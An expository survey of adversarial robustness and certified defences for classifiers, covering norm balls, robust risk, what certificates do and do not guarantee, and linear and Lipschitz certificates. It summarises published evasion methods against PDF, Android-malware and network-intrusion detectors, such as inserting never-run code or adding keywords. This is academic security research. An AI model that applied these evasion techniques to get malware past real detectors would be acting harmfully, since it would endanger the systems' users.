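# Adversarial feature perturbations and certified robustness

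## What a bounded feature perturbation is and what a certificate claims

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and not spam. When a classifier has learned its rule from examples, someone can often change its answer by deliberately altering an input by an amount that a person would hardly notice. The study of this weakness is called adversarial robustness. Some researchers build attacks to find out how small a harmful change can be. Others try to prove, for a given model and a stated limit on the size of the change, that no permitted change alters the prediction. Such a proof is called a certificate, but the word now covers several different statements, and a reader who wants to rely on a certificate needs to know which one is meant.

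### Scores, margin and loss

The input to a classifier is a vector x of d numbers called features, such as the brightness of a pixel or the count of a keyword in a file. The classifier is a function h that maps x to one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin at x is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. When the margin is small, a slight change in the scores can change the prediction. How far the features must move to cause that change also depends on the model, because the same change in features shifts some models' scores much more than others'.

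A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) measures how poorly the scores h(x) fit the true class y. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Training usually uses a smoother substitute, such as the cross-entropy, which rises as the model's probability for the true class falls.

### Norms and balls

An attacker adds a shift δ to the features, so that the model receives x + δ instead of x. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number, which we can use to limit the attacker. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the features. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature. The usual perturbation set is a ball of radius ε around x, which contains all the inputs within distance ε of x. With two features, the ball is a diamond for ℓ1, a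 circle for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), illustrates these shapes.

With the same ε, a model's prediction at an input can be stable in one norm and unstable in another. Suppose a toy model has two features and two classes, A and B. Class A receives the score x₁ + x₂, and class B always receives 0.9. At x = (0.5, 0.5) the model predicts A with a margin of 0.1. Lowering both features by 0.055 reduces the score of A to 0.89 and flips the prediction to B. This shift has an ℓ1 size of 0.11, an ℓ2 size of about 0.078 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.055. If ε is 0.08, the shift is within the bound in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but not in ℓ1. No shift within the ℓ1 bound flips this prediction, because x₁ + x₂ can fall by at most 0.08 there and a flip needs a fall of more than 0.1.

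The difference between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of the same radius grows with the number of features. For an image of 784 pixels, the ℓ2 distance from the centre to a corner of the ℓ∞ ball is √784 = 28 times the radius. A radius is therefore meaningless without its norm, and choosing both is a difficult modelling decision.

### How evasion became a subject

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. Many papers instead date the field to the discovery in 2013 and 2014 that deep networks are fragile, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception.

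Extending this to non-linear models took longer. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper from 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) treated evasion as an optimisation problem in which the attacker reduces the detector's score for "malicious" as far as possible while staying within a maximum distance of the original sample. Their main test case was a malicious-PDF detector whose features were keyword counts. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords and measured distance as the total number added, which is an ℓ1 distance. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time.

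Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently found the same weakness in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest ℓ2 shift that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried on every network they studied. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial shifts of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with σ = 1 reduced it only to 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks trained on entirely separate examples, but the effect was much weaker, with error rates of 5 to 8% compared with an ordinary rate of about 2%.

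*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples in terms of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The worst case matters because a model can tolerate nearly every shift in a ball, and so usually withstand random noise, yet still fail at the one an attacker would pick.

All of this concerns evasion, in which the attacker can change only the input to a finished model. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data to influence which model is produced. The certificates described here take h as fixed and do not protect against poisoning or against an attacker who steals the model. A full threat model also states what the attacker wants and knows. An attacker who can read the model's parameters will usually find better shifts, but a certificate holds whatever the attacker knows, because its proof covers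 every δ in the ball.

### Robust loss and robust risk

The robust loss of a model on an example (x, y) is the largest loss that any allowed shift can produce:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(h(x + δ), y)

In the toy model, with A as the true class and the 0-1 loss, the robust loss at ε = 0.08 is 0 for the ℓ1 ball and 1 for the other two. The robust risk is the expected value of this quantity on a fresh example from the data distribution D:

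R(h) = E over (x, y) from D of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ]

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, focused on this expression and trained networks by trying to minimise it. The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker sees each example before choosing a shift for it. An attacker who had to use the same shift for all examples would be much weaker. If ε is zero, the robust risk equals the ordinary risk. With the 0-1 loss, the robust risk is the probability that the model misclassifies a fresh example, either unchanged or after some allowed shift. The robust accuracy is one minus that probability.

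The maximum in the formula is hard to compute because a ball contains infinitely many points and the loss of a neural network has no simple shape over them. The expectation is unknown because we have only a finite number of examples from D. These problems are unrelated, and much of the confusion about certificates comes from treating them as one, when the first calls for proof techniques and the second for statistics.

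### Three claims that share a name

A certificate for a single input claims that, for a given model, input x, norm and ε, every allowed x + δ receives the same class as x. One way to prove this, in the formulation of Li and colleagues, is to find the smallest lead that the predicted class has over each rival anywhere in the ball. If all of those minima are positive, no allowed shift changes the class. Finding them exactly is NP-complete for common networks, so the computing time can grow extremely fast with network size, and most methods instead compute a provable lower bound on each minimum. Any such proof concerns a fixed function, so it needs no data set and no assumption about where x came from. Methods that add random noise do have a failure probability β, commonly 0.1%, but it comes from the noise they draw, not from the origin of the input.

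Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof of stability exists. A figure of 90% applies only to the inputs in that test set. If someone picked only easy inputs, the figure would still be true, but it would be nearly useless.

The claim about unseen data is that, with probability at least 1 − β, the robust risk lies below some number. This is the only claim that generalizes from a sample to inputs outside it. It assumes that the n examples in the sample and all future inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, and β is the chance that the n examples are unrepresentative. If the distribution changes after deployment, the bound no longer applies, but a new proof of stability for any single input is still valid.

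There are also hybrids. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces the slow proof at each input with a fast approval rule, tuned on a calibration sample. The sample and the new clean input must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which is a slightly weaker condition than independent draws. The method limits how often, on average, the rule approves an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped. The true rate for one particular calibration sample can exceed that limit, and the method guarantees nothing about any particular input or class. The gain in speed may justify accepting this weaker guarantee.

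### Stable is not the same as correct

None of the proofs at a single input uses the true class. If the toy input's true class is B, the ℓ1 certificate at ε = 0.08 still holds, and it guarantees that the model answers A throughout the diamond. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, explains that where a model is confidently wrong, a certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong nearby. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true class at prediction time, which would make the model unnecessary.

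Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates may be "more security theater than actual security". They object that the usual description of a certified radius, as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, assumes that the input itself is clean. A deployed model may receive an input that someone has already altered, and that input can also have a certificate.

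The objection from Cullen and colleagues seems to me too strong in one important case, when the attacker is known to move x by at most ε. Distance is symmetric, so x then lies within ε of the altered input. A certificate of radius ε at the altered input therefore also covers x, which means the attack did not change the predicted class. Cullen and colleagues accept this when the attacker's limit is known. Their objection applies when the attacker may exceed ε, which no certificate can rule out.

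A certificate can be valid but meaningless, since a model that returns the same class for every input is perfectly stable. Certified accuracy is meant to exclude such cases by counting only inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, as *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) stresses. This only partly solves the problem. If 95% of the traffic in a test set is harmless, a model that labels everything harmless has a certified accuracy of 95% at every radius.

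Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in use. They compare the model's prediction on the altered input with its original prediction, the true class of the original input, or the true class of the altered input. The definitions coincide if the model was right about the original input and no allowed shift changes the true class. A certificate at one input rules out a change of prediction, while the robust loss uses the true class of the original. The comparison with the true class of the altered input is arguably the one we care about, but as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, it is usually impossible to measure because nobody has labelled the altered inputs. The difference between the definitions becomes serious when ε is large. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, with pixels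 between 0 and 1, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, and a model that gave every image its original class throughout that ball would be wrong to do so.

### Bounding robust accuracy from both sides

For most networks of interest, nobody can compute the true robust accuracy on a test set. It is possible to trap it between two numbers. Every input that counts towards certified accuracy really is correct and stable, so certified accuracy cannot exceed the true figure. (With noise-based methods this holds up to the failure probability β.) On the other side, every input on which an attack succeeds really is vulnerable, so accuracy under attack cannot fall below the true figure:

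certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The inequalities hold for one model on one test set, with the same norm and the same ε. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) reports an example in which accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are unusually close. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, its network classified 98.93% of the unaltered test images correctly. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, accuracy under attack was 98.03% and certified accuracy was 97.95%. Both the attack and the proof failed on only eight of the 10,000 test images, so the network's robustness on those eight is unknown.

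The gap is often much wider, and its width alone does not show whether the proof was too loose or the attack too weak. When a method fails to certify an input, the input may be vulnerable or the proof may be too loose. Li and colleagues found that many methods were too slow or certified almost nothing on larger networks, but those networks could still be quite robust. Likewise, an attack may fail because the input is robust or because the attack is weak. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the result of an attack as an upper bound that stronger attacks tighten. In the PDF experiments, neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than support vector machines. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions of the score, where their search had no slope to follow and stopped. After they added a term that drew the search towards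 typical harmless files, it succeeded far more often against the same networks.

Both bounds describe the test set. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as a probability over the whole data distribution and call certified accuracy a lower bound on it. This is slightly imprecise, because certified accuracy on a favorable sample of test inputs can exceed robust accuracy on the distribution. Determining how large the excess could be requires a statistical argument, since proofs about individual inputs don't account for sampling error.

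## Choosing the norm, the radius and the scale of the features

The bounds on robust accuracy from proofs and from attacks both depend on the perturbation set. The evaluator has to choose this set before proving or testing begins, and a proof cannot make up for a poor choice.

The choice determines which features the attacker can change, how to measure a change, how large it may be, and whether the altered vector must still describe something that could exist. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also ask where the attacker starts. The most restricted attacker in their scheme receives a random input and may make only changes that no human could detect. A less restricted attacker can change the input visibly as long as the content survives. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to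 get past a copyright filter. Other attackers don't have to stay close to an original. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything. A norm ball needs a centre, so it describes only attackers who must stay near a given input.

A certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows, but it can be easier to obtain when the attacker's goal is limited. The owner of a malware detector mostly worries that a malicious file will be classified as harmless, so proofs for harmless files matter less. With many classes, proving that a perturbation can't change the prediction to one target class can give a larger radius than proving that it can't change the prediction at all, because fewer classes have to be ruled out.

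### What the same radius allows in different norms

A colour image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels and 3,072 features, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Researchers often test models on such images with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 or an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, on a scale where each feature runs from 0 to 1. Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so 8/255 is a change of eight levels.

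Neither the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 nor the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the other. At the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, every feature has moved by the full 8/255. These are its farthest points from the centre, at an ℓ2 distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 radius. An attacker who spreads a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 0.5 evenly can move each feature by only 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. If the attacker changes only one feature, it can move by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

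| Shift of a 3,072-feature image | Features changed (ℓ0) | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Every feature by 2.3/255 | 3,072 | 27.7 | 0.50 | 0.009 |
| 100 features by 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| One feature by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

A certificate in one norm implies a certificate in another, but usually at a much smaller radius. Stability in the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 proves stability in the ℓ∞ ball of radius about 2.3/255, because the second ball fits inside the first. A certificate for the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 carries over only to the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, about 0.031, because any larger ℓ2 ball would let a single feature change by more than 8/255.

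Choosing a norm means guessing which changes take the attacker effort. The ℓ1 norm suits an attacker whose effort grows with the total amount of change, such as the PDF attacker of Biggio and colleagues, for whom each added keyword took more effort. If the attacker can change a few features by any amount, for example with a sticker, the limit should be on the number k of altered features. Researchers call this an ℓ0 limit, although the count is not truly a norm, since doubling a shift leaves it unchanged. *Beyond ℓp*, a guide to threat models for verifying neural networks, explains that an exhaustive proof would have to consider every possible set of k features. The guide puts the number of sets in the billions for k = 10 and about 3,000 features, but this is far too low, since 3,072 features give about 2 × 10²⁸ sets.

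### Features with different units

Unlike pixels, which share one scale, the columns of a table usually have different scales, so a single ε is meaningful only once the scale of each column is fixed. The common method is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation s_j in the training data. A standardised shift of ε equals a shift of ε × s_j in the original units.

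Suppose an intrusion detector classifies network flows, which are records of single connections, by their number of packets, total bytes and mean packet size. The features are standardized, and their standard deviations are 20 packets, 40,000 bytes and 300 bytes. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 then allows shifts of up to 2 packets, 4,000 bytes and 30 bytes. These limits depend on how much ordinary traffic varies, not on what an attacker can change. If the operator retrains the detector on a busier network, where the packet count has a standard deviation of 60, the same radius allows a shift of up to 6 packets. The old and new models could therefore have the same certified accuracy at 0.1 but be certified against different changes in traffic.

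Rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 makes ε depend on extreme values instead. If nearly all flows have fewer than 100 packets but one has 10,000, a radius of 0.1 allows a shift of about 1,000 packets, compared with about 10 without the outlier. Scaling can also cause confusion with images, because many networks divide each colour value by a standard deviation of roughly 0.25 before the first layer. A radius of 8/255 measured after that division is 2/255 before it, so a reader who assumes the original scale overstates the guaranteed radius fourfold.

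It is safer to set the limits openly, with a weighted norm that gives each feature its own limit w_j:

weighted ℓ∞: max over j of |δ_j| / w_j ≤ 1

weighted ℓ2: sum over j of (δ_j / w_j)² ≤ 1

The weighted ℓ∞ limit describes a box with sides of different lengths, and the weighted ℓ2 limit describes an ellipsoid. Standardising the features and using an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 radius of ε is the special case w_j = ε × s_j. Features that the attacker cannot change are held fixed. Dividing each of the other features by its w_j turns the weighted norm into an ordinary one, so weighted norms need no new proof technique.

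A norm limits increases and decreases in a feature equally, but an attacker may not be equally able to make both. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes constraints with a separate lower and upper bound for each feature. If an attacker can add calls to a program but cannot remove them, the lower bound on the change in those features is zero.

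### Counts and categories

A ball also contains vectors that no real data could produce. With the limits above, the packet count can change by at most 2 in either direction, but the ball also includes fractional changes, such as 1.37 packets. If the standard deviation were 5, the limit would be half a packet, so the attacker could not change the count at all. The attack in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) shifts malicious flows towards the average harmless flow and then corrects the result, because plain interpolation can give negative byte counts and fractional packets.

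Impossible points affect proofs and attacks differently. A certificate for the whole ball stays valid because it also covers the whole-number points, but a fractional point may block a proof that would have succeeded for real flows. An attack that succeeds only at a fractional point produces an input that nobody could send. If it is counted as a success, accuracy under attack may fall below the true robust accuracy for real flows and no longer be an upper bound on it.

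Categories have no natural distances. Internet protocols have official numbers, such as 1 for ICMP, 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP, but a distance based on them would arbitrarily put TCP closer to ICMP than to UDP. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each category its own feature, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. Switching from TCP to UDP then changes two features by 1 each, a shift of size 2 in ℓ1, √2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 excludes this switch but includes meaningless blends such as nine-tenths TCP and one-tenth UDP.

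Standardising makes this odder still, because the size of a flip then depends on how common the flag is. A yes-or-no flag that applies to half of all flows has a standard deviation of 0.5, so flipping it is a shift of 2 standard deviations. If the flag applies to 1% of flows, the shift is about 10, although the attacker's effort may be the same. For categories, it makes more sense to list the permitted switches, limit how many can happen at once, and prove stability over all the resulting combinations.

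### Feature space and problem space

Attackers usually edit files, packets or web pages rather than the feature vectors that software computes from them. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of real objects the problem space and write φ for the mapping from objects to features. For software, φ usually has no inverse, so an attacker who knows which feature vector would evade the detector still has to find a program that produces it. The attacker must be able to make the change, and the altered program must behave as before, look plausible to a person and survive preprocessing such as dead-code removal. Meeting these requirements tends to change other features too, so the detector receives x + δ + η, where x is the original feature vector, δ is the intended change and η is the side effects.

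The invented detector shows that a feature-space ball can include impossible flows and still exclude changes an attacker can easily make. Suppose a flow has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, with a mean packet size of 500 bytes. Raising the mean to 530 while leaving the other features alone stays within the radius of 0.1, but no such flow exists, since 10 packets with a mean of 530 bytes would total 5,300 bytes. If the attacker instead adds two packets of 40 bytes each, the count rises by 2 and the total by 80, both within their limits. But the mean falls to about 423 bytes, a standardised shift of −0.26, so a certificate at 0.1 does not cover the change.

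The same is true of real intrusion data. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that some flow features are exact functions of others, so an unconstrained ℓ∞ shift can produce records that no flow could generate. The tests in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) enforced eight relations between features, but this did not guarantee that a real packet sequence existed for every altered flow. Some of the features also depended on the victim's replies, which an attacker can influence only indirectly.

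Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the matching constraints. The reverse holds if the attacker can also produce every permitted shift in a real object, as with digital images, where the attacker can set each pixel separately. So if no permitted feature shift changes a prediction, no real attack can change it either, provided the permitted shifts include everything the attacker can do. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites this framework to explain why success rates in feature space "systematically overestimate" realisable ones. That claim holds only under the same condition, because a small ℓp ball may leave out real attacks that lie further away, and success rates within it can then be too low.

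Pierazzi and colleagues tested such distant attacks on DREBIN, a linear Android malware detector whose features record whether an app contains particular components, such as permissions and web addresses. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that evasion requires more feature changes. They took working code from harmless apps and inserted it into malware behind conditions that are never true, so the added code never runs. Except for apps on which their software crashed, they produced an evasive version of every malicious app that the detectors had caught.

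Sec-SVM did force them to change more features, but inserting the code still took less than 100 seconds in most cases, and evading Sec-SVM altered the finished apps little more than evading DREBIN did, by measures such as app size. They conclude that the original evaluation of Sec-SVM, which measured an attacker's effort by the size of the feature shift, overestimated its robustness. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) reports a similar failure of a certified feature-space defence for network traffic, and suggests certifying against a limited number of inserted packets instead.

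### Words and embeddings

Neural text classifiers usually turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Words with related meanings tend to have nearby embeddings. One can certify a classifier against every shift of the embeddings up to a radius ε, but almost all the points within that radius are not the embedding of any word. An attacker who can only edit the text can only replace one word's embedding with another's.

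The text attack that Pierazzi and colleagues analyse swaps words for similar ones and replaces characters with lookalikes. A given ball may contain only some of these changes. A misspelling that a reader hardly notices can turn a familiar word into one the model has never seen, with an unrelated embedding. Inserting one word at the start shifts every later word by one position, so if the features are the embeddings in order, nearly all of them change.

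Certifying against the edits themselves avoids this mismatch. An embedding certificate can also help if its ball contains every permitted edit. The number of edited texts is finite but grows quickly with the number of replaceable words. A sentence with ten replaceable words, each with four permitted synonyms, has 5¹⁰ versions, or nearly ten million. The certificate's relevance also depends on the quality of the synonym list, which someone has to compile.

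### The objection that norm balls describe no real attacker

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need changes too small for a human to notice, and found no compelling case. Papers often justified studying such changes with the example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and that the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Malware authors also have no reason to stay close to a randomly chosen file.

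ℓp distance also matches human perception poorly. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images the change is large in any ℓp norm. To test how far ℓp robustness extends to other kinds of change, Gilmer and colleagues took the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. They let an attacker change background pixels freely, but not the digit or its immediate surroundings. Accuracy under attack fell to zero, although a person could still read the digits. Even drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled the network, after a median of six tries.

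Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs and hopes for a mistake. (An attacker who selects many such inputs changes the distribution, which requires a different kind of bound.) Many defences raise the ordinary error rate, which makes this attack more likely to succeed. Gilmer and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that a higher test error makes a system less secure.

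Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees in a separate passage, arguing that an error attackers can easily find and reproduce may matter more than its share of ordinary inputs suggests. The paper reproduces a comparison by Kannan and colleagues in which one defended network beat an undefended one only if attackers of the tested kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. Whether ℓp robustness is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how often attacks occur, which few operators know.

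The objection is convincing against papers that claim security benefits without naming an attacker, but it does not apply to every bounded perturbation set. Gilmer and colleagues themselves exempt earlier spam research that used an ℓ0 limit and gave a realistic reason for it.

### When the true class changes inside the ball

A ball can also be too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for permitted perturbations that change what a person sees but leave the model's answer unchanged. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program found a similar training image of a different class, after small rotations and translations, and used it to guide changes to the digit within the limit. One author also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration succeeded if at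 least 70% of them agreed on a new class.

At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, 21% of the automatic alterations and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. At 0.4, 37% of the automatic ones and 88% of the handmade ones did. A radius of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey, so a radius close to that, such as 0.4, gives a skilled person plenty of room to redraw a digit.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published model with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the model predicted the original class for 96% but matched the human labels for only 63%. On the handmade ones, it matched the human labels for 12%. The proofs were still correct, but the 87% does not measure the model's accuracy on altered digits.

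Robust training also seems to make this failure more common. Among digits that people read differently after they were altered at radius 0.3, an undefended network matched the new human label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that radius never matched it. The comparison used a few dozen images at most.

It is unclear how far the problem extends to the radii commonly used for photographs. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ shifts of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. That is about three times the usual radius of 8/255, so the result casts less doubt on the usual radius but does not justify it. For ImageNet, they cite a shift of 16/255 that made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class.

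### The case for certifying norm balls anyway

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend robustness within small norm balls as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. The argument is persuasive for images at small radii, because a model that changes its answer when pixels change by one or two levels of brightness is relying on something irrelevant, whether or not an attacker would exploit it. The argument is weaker for malware or network flows, where a model may fail only at feature vectors that match no real file or flow.

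They also argue that nobody can define similarity of meaning precisely enough to prove anything about it. A second network could judge whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both. Tramèr and colleagues criticize norm balls, but they prove a result that supports this point. If a distance always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes, one could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as the original task, and any practical choice will be an approximation.

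Defining the ball outside pixel space partly answers Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about visible changes. Mangal and colleagues point to certificates for rotation, which bound the angle instead of the change in each pixel. Such a certificate covers a small rotation even if it changes pixel values a lot, but it doesn't cover other changes, such as a redrawn background.

The most specific claim by Mangal and colleagues is a theorem that expected accuracy cannot fall below the certified accuracy over the whole data distribution, whatever shifts of size up to ε an attacker applies to inputs from that distribution. The theorem assumes that inputs of different classes lie at least 2ε apart and that the true class stays the same within ε of every input. They call these assumptions mild and say that the first makes the second feasible.

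The MNIST experiment shows that separation between the classes is not enough for the theorem to apply. Real threes and fives may lie far apart, but people also assign classes to drawings in between, which never occur in the data. At a radius of 0.4, the true class often changes within the ball, so the theorem does not apply. At much smaller radii, its assumptions are more plausible, and the defence succeeds at those radii.

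A defensible ε must cover the changes an attacker can make and be smaller than the distance at which the true class first changes. Sometimes no radius meets both conditions. Gilmer and colleagues changed the backgrounds of MNIST digits so much that a ball large enough to include the altered images would also contain other digits. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an ℓ2 perturbation of size 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A model that was stable throughout that ball would classify the pineapple as a goldfinch, but a certificate with a smaller radius would not cover the noise.

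## Certificates for linear models and Lipschitz-bounded networks

A proof of robustness has to cover every shift within the chosen radius, measured in the chosen norm. For a linear model, a short formula gives the worst shift exactly. Neural networks have no such formula, but a weaker version of the same argument works if the designer limits how quickly the scores can change as the input shifts.

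### The exact worst case for a linear score

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. It predicts the first class if the score is positive and the second if it is negative. A shift δ changes the score by w·δ, and Hölder's inequality limits that change:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm on w is the dual of the norm on the shift. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞. An attacker limited to shifts of radius ε can therefore lower the score by at most ε times the dual norm of w.

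The attacker can also achieve this fall. In ℓ2, the best shift points directly against w. In ℓ∞, the attacker moves every feature by the full ε, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. In ℓ1, the attacker spends all of ε on the feature with the largest weight. The distance from x to the nearest input with a score of zero is therefore exactly

radius = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

Take w = (3, −4), b = −1 and x = (2, 0.5). The score is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3.

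| Norm of the shift | Dual norm of w | Certified radius | Shift that brings the score to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 3/5 = 0.6 | (−0.36, 0.48) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | (−3/7, 3/7) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | (0, 0.75) |

Every shift smaller than the radius leaves the score positive, and no method could certify a larger radius. With more than two classes, the same calculation gives a radius for each class other than the predicted one, equal to the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The smallest of these radii is the certified radius.

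If each feature has its own limit, the most the score can fall is the sum, over all features, of the weight's absolute value times the feature's limit. If the first feature in the example can move by 0.5 and the second by 0.1, the score can fall by at most 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.9, so it stays above 1.

With many features, small weights can add up to a large dual norm. Suppose a model has 784 features and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 78.4, so an ℓ∞ shift of 0.05 can move the score by 0.05 × 78.4 = 3.92. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move it by only about 0.14. Even a linear model can therefore be stable under random noise but vulnerable to attack. Brau and colleagues use the linear classifier to distinguish certifiability from robustness, since it is trivial to certify but not robust if its scores are small compared with its weights.

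### The robust loss of linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y as θ·x, and its usual loss is the square of the residual r = y − θ·x. After a shift, the residual becomes r − θ·δ. Hölder's inequality limits θ·δ to the range from −ε‖θ‖ to ε‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is again the dual norm, and the attacker can reach both ends. The worst shift pushes the residual further from zero:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − θ·(x + δ))² = (|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖)²

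In ℓ2, the shift that attains this maximum is −ε × sign(r) × θ/‖θ‖. If the residual is zero, shifts of size ε along θ and −θ increase the loss equally. With a residual of 1, ‖θ‖ = 5 and ε = 0.1, the attacker adds 0.5 to the residual, and the loss rises from 1 to 1.5² = 2.25.

Expanding the square and averaging over the n training examples gives

average of r² + 2ε‖θ‖ × average of |r| + ε²‖θ‖²

The first term is the ordinary loss. For ℓ2 shifts, the last term is a multiple of the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights, the penalty that ridge regression adds to prevent overfitting. Training against an attacker therefore regularises the model by discouraging large weights. For ℓ∞ shifts, the dual norm is ℓ1, the norm that the lasso penalises, and penalising it tends to set some weights to exactly zero.

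The match with ridge and lasso is not exact. The middle term penalizes large weights more when the model fits the data badly, and neither method has an equivalent. The penalty strength is also set differently. Practitioners usually tune a ridge penalty for accuracy on held-out data and need less of it as the data set grows, whereas ε describes what an attacker can do, regardless of the amount of data. The formula holds for any fixed θ, so it is also useful in Bayesian linear regression, where θ is random.

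Linear classifiers have a similar closed form. For any loss that falls as the score of the true class rises, the robust loss is the ordinary loss at a score lowered by ε‖w‖. For example, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s), where the score s is signed so that it is positive for a correct prediction, and its robust version is max(0, 1 − s + ε‖w‖). In the example above, with s = 3 and ‖w‖ = 5, an ℓ2 attacker causes no loss with ε = 0.3 and a loss of 0.5 with ε = 0.5, whereas a ridge penalty would add a positive term for the weights in both cases.

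### From weights to Lipschitz constants

In a network, the effect of a shift depends on where the input is, so no single weight vector describes it. An upper limit on the effect can take its place. A function h is L-Lipschitz if, for all inputs x and x′,

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this condition holds. For a linear score, it is the dual norm of the weight vector w. The condition applies to the scores rather than the predicted class, because an arbitrarily small step across a decision boundary can change the class.

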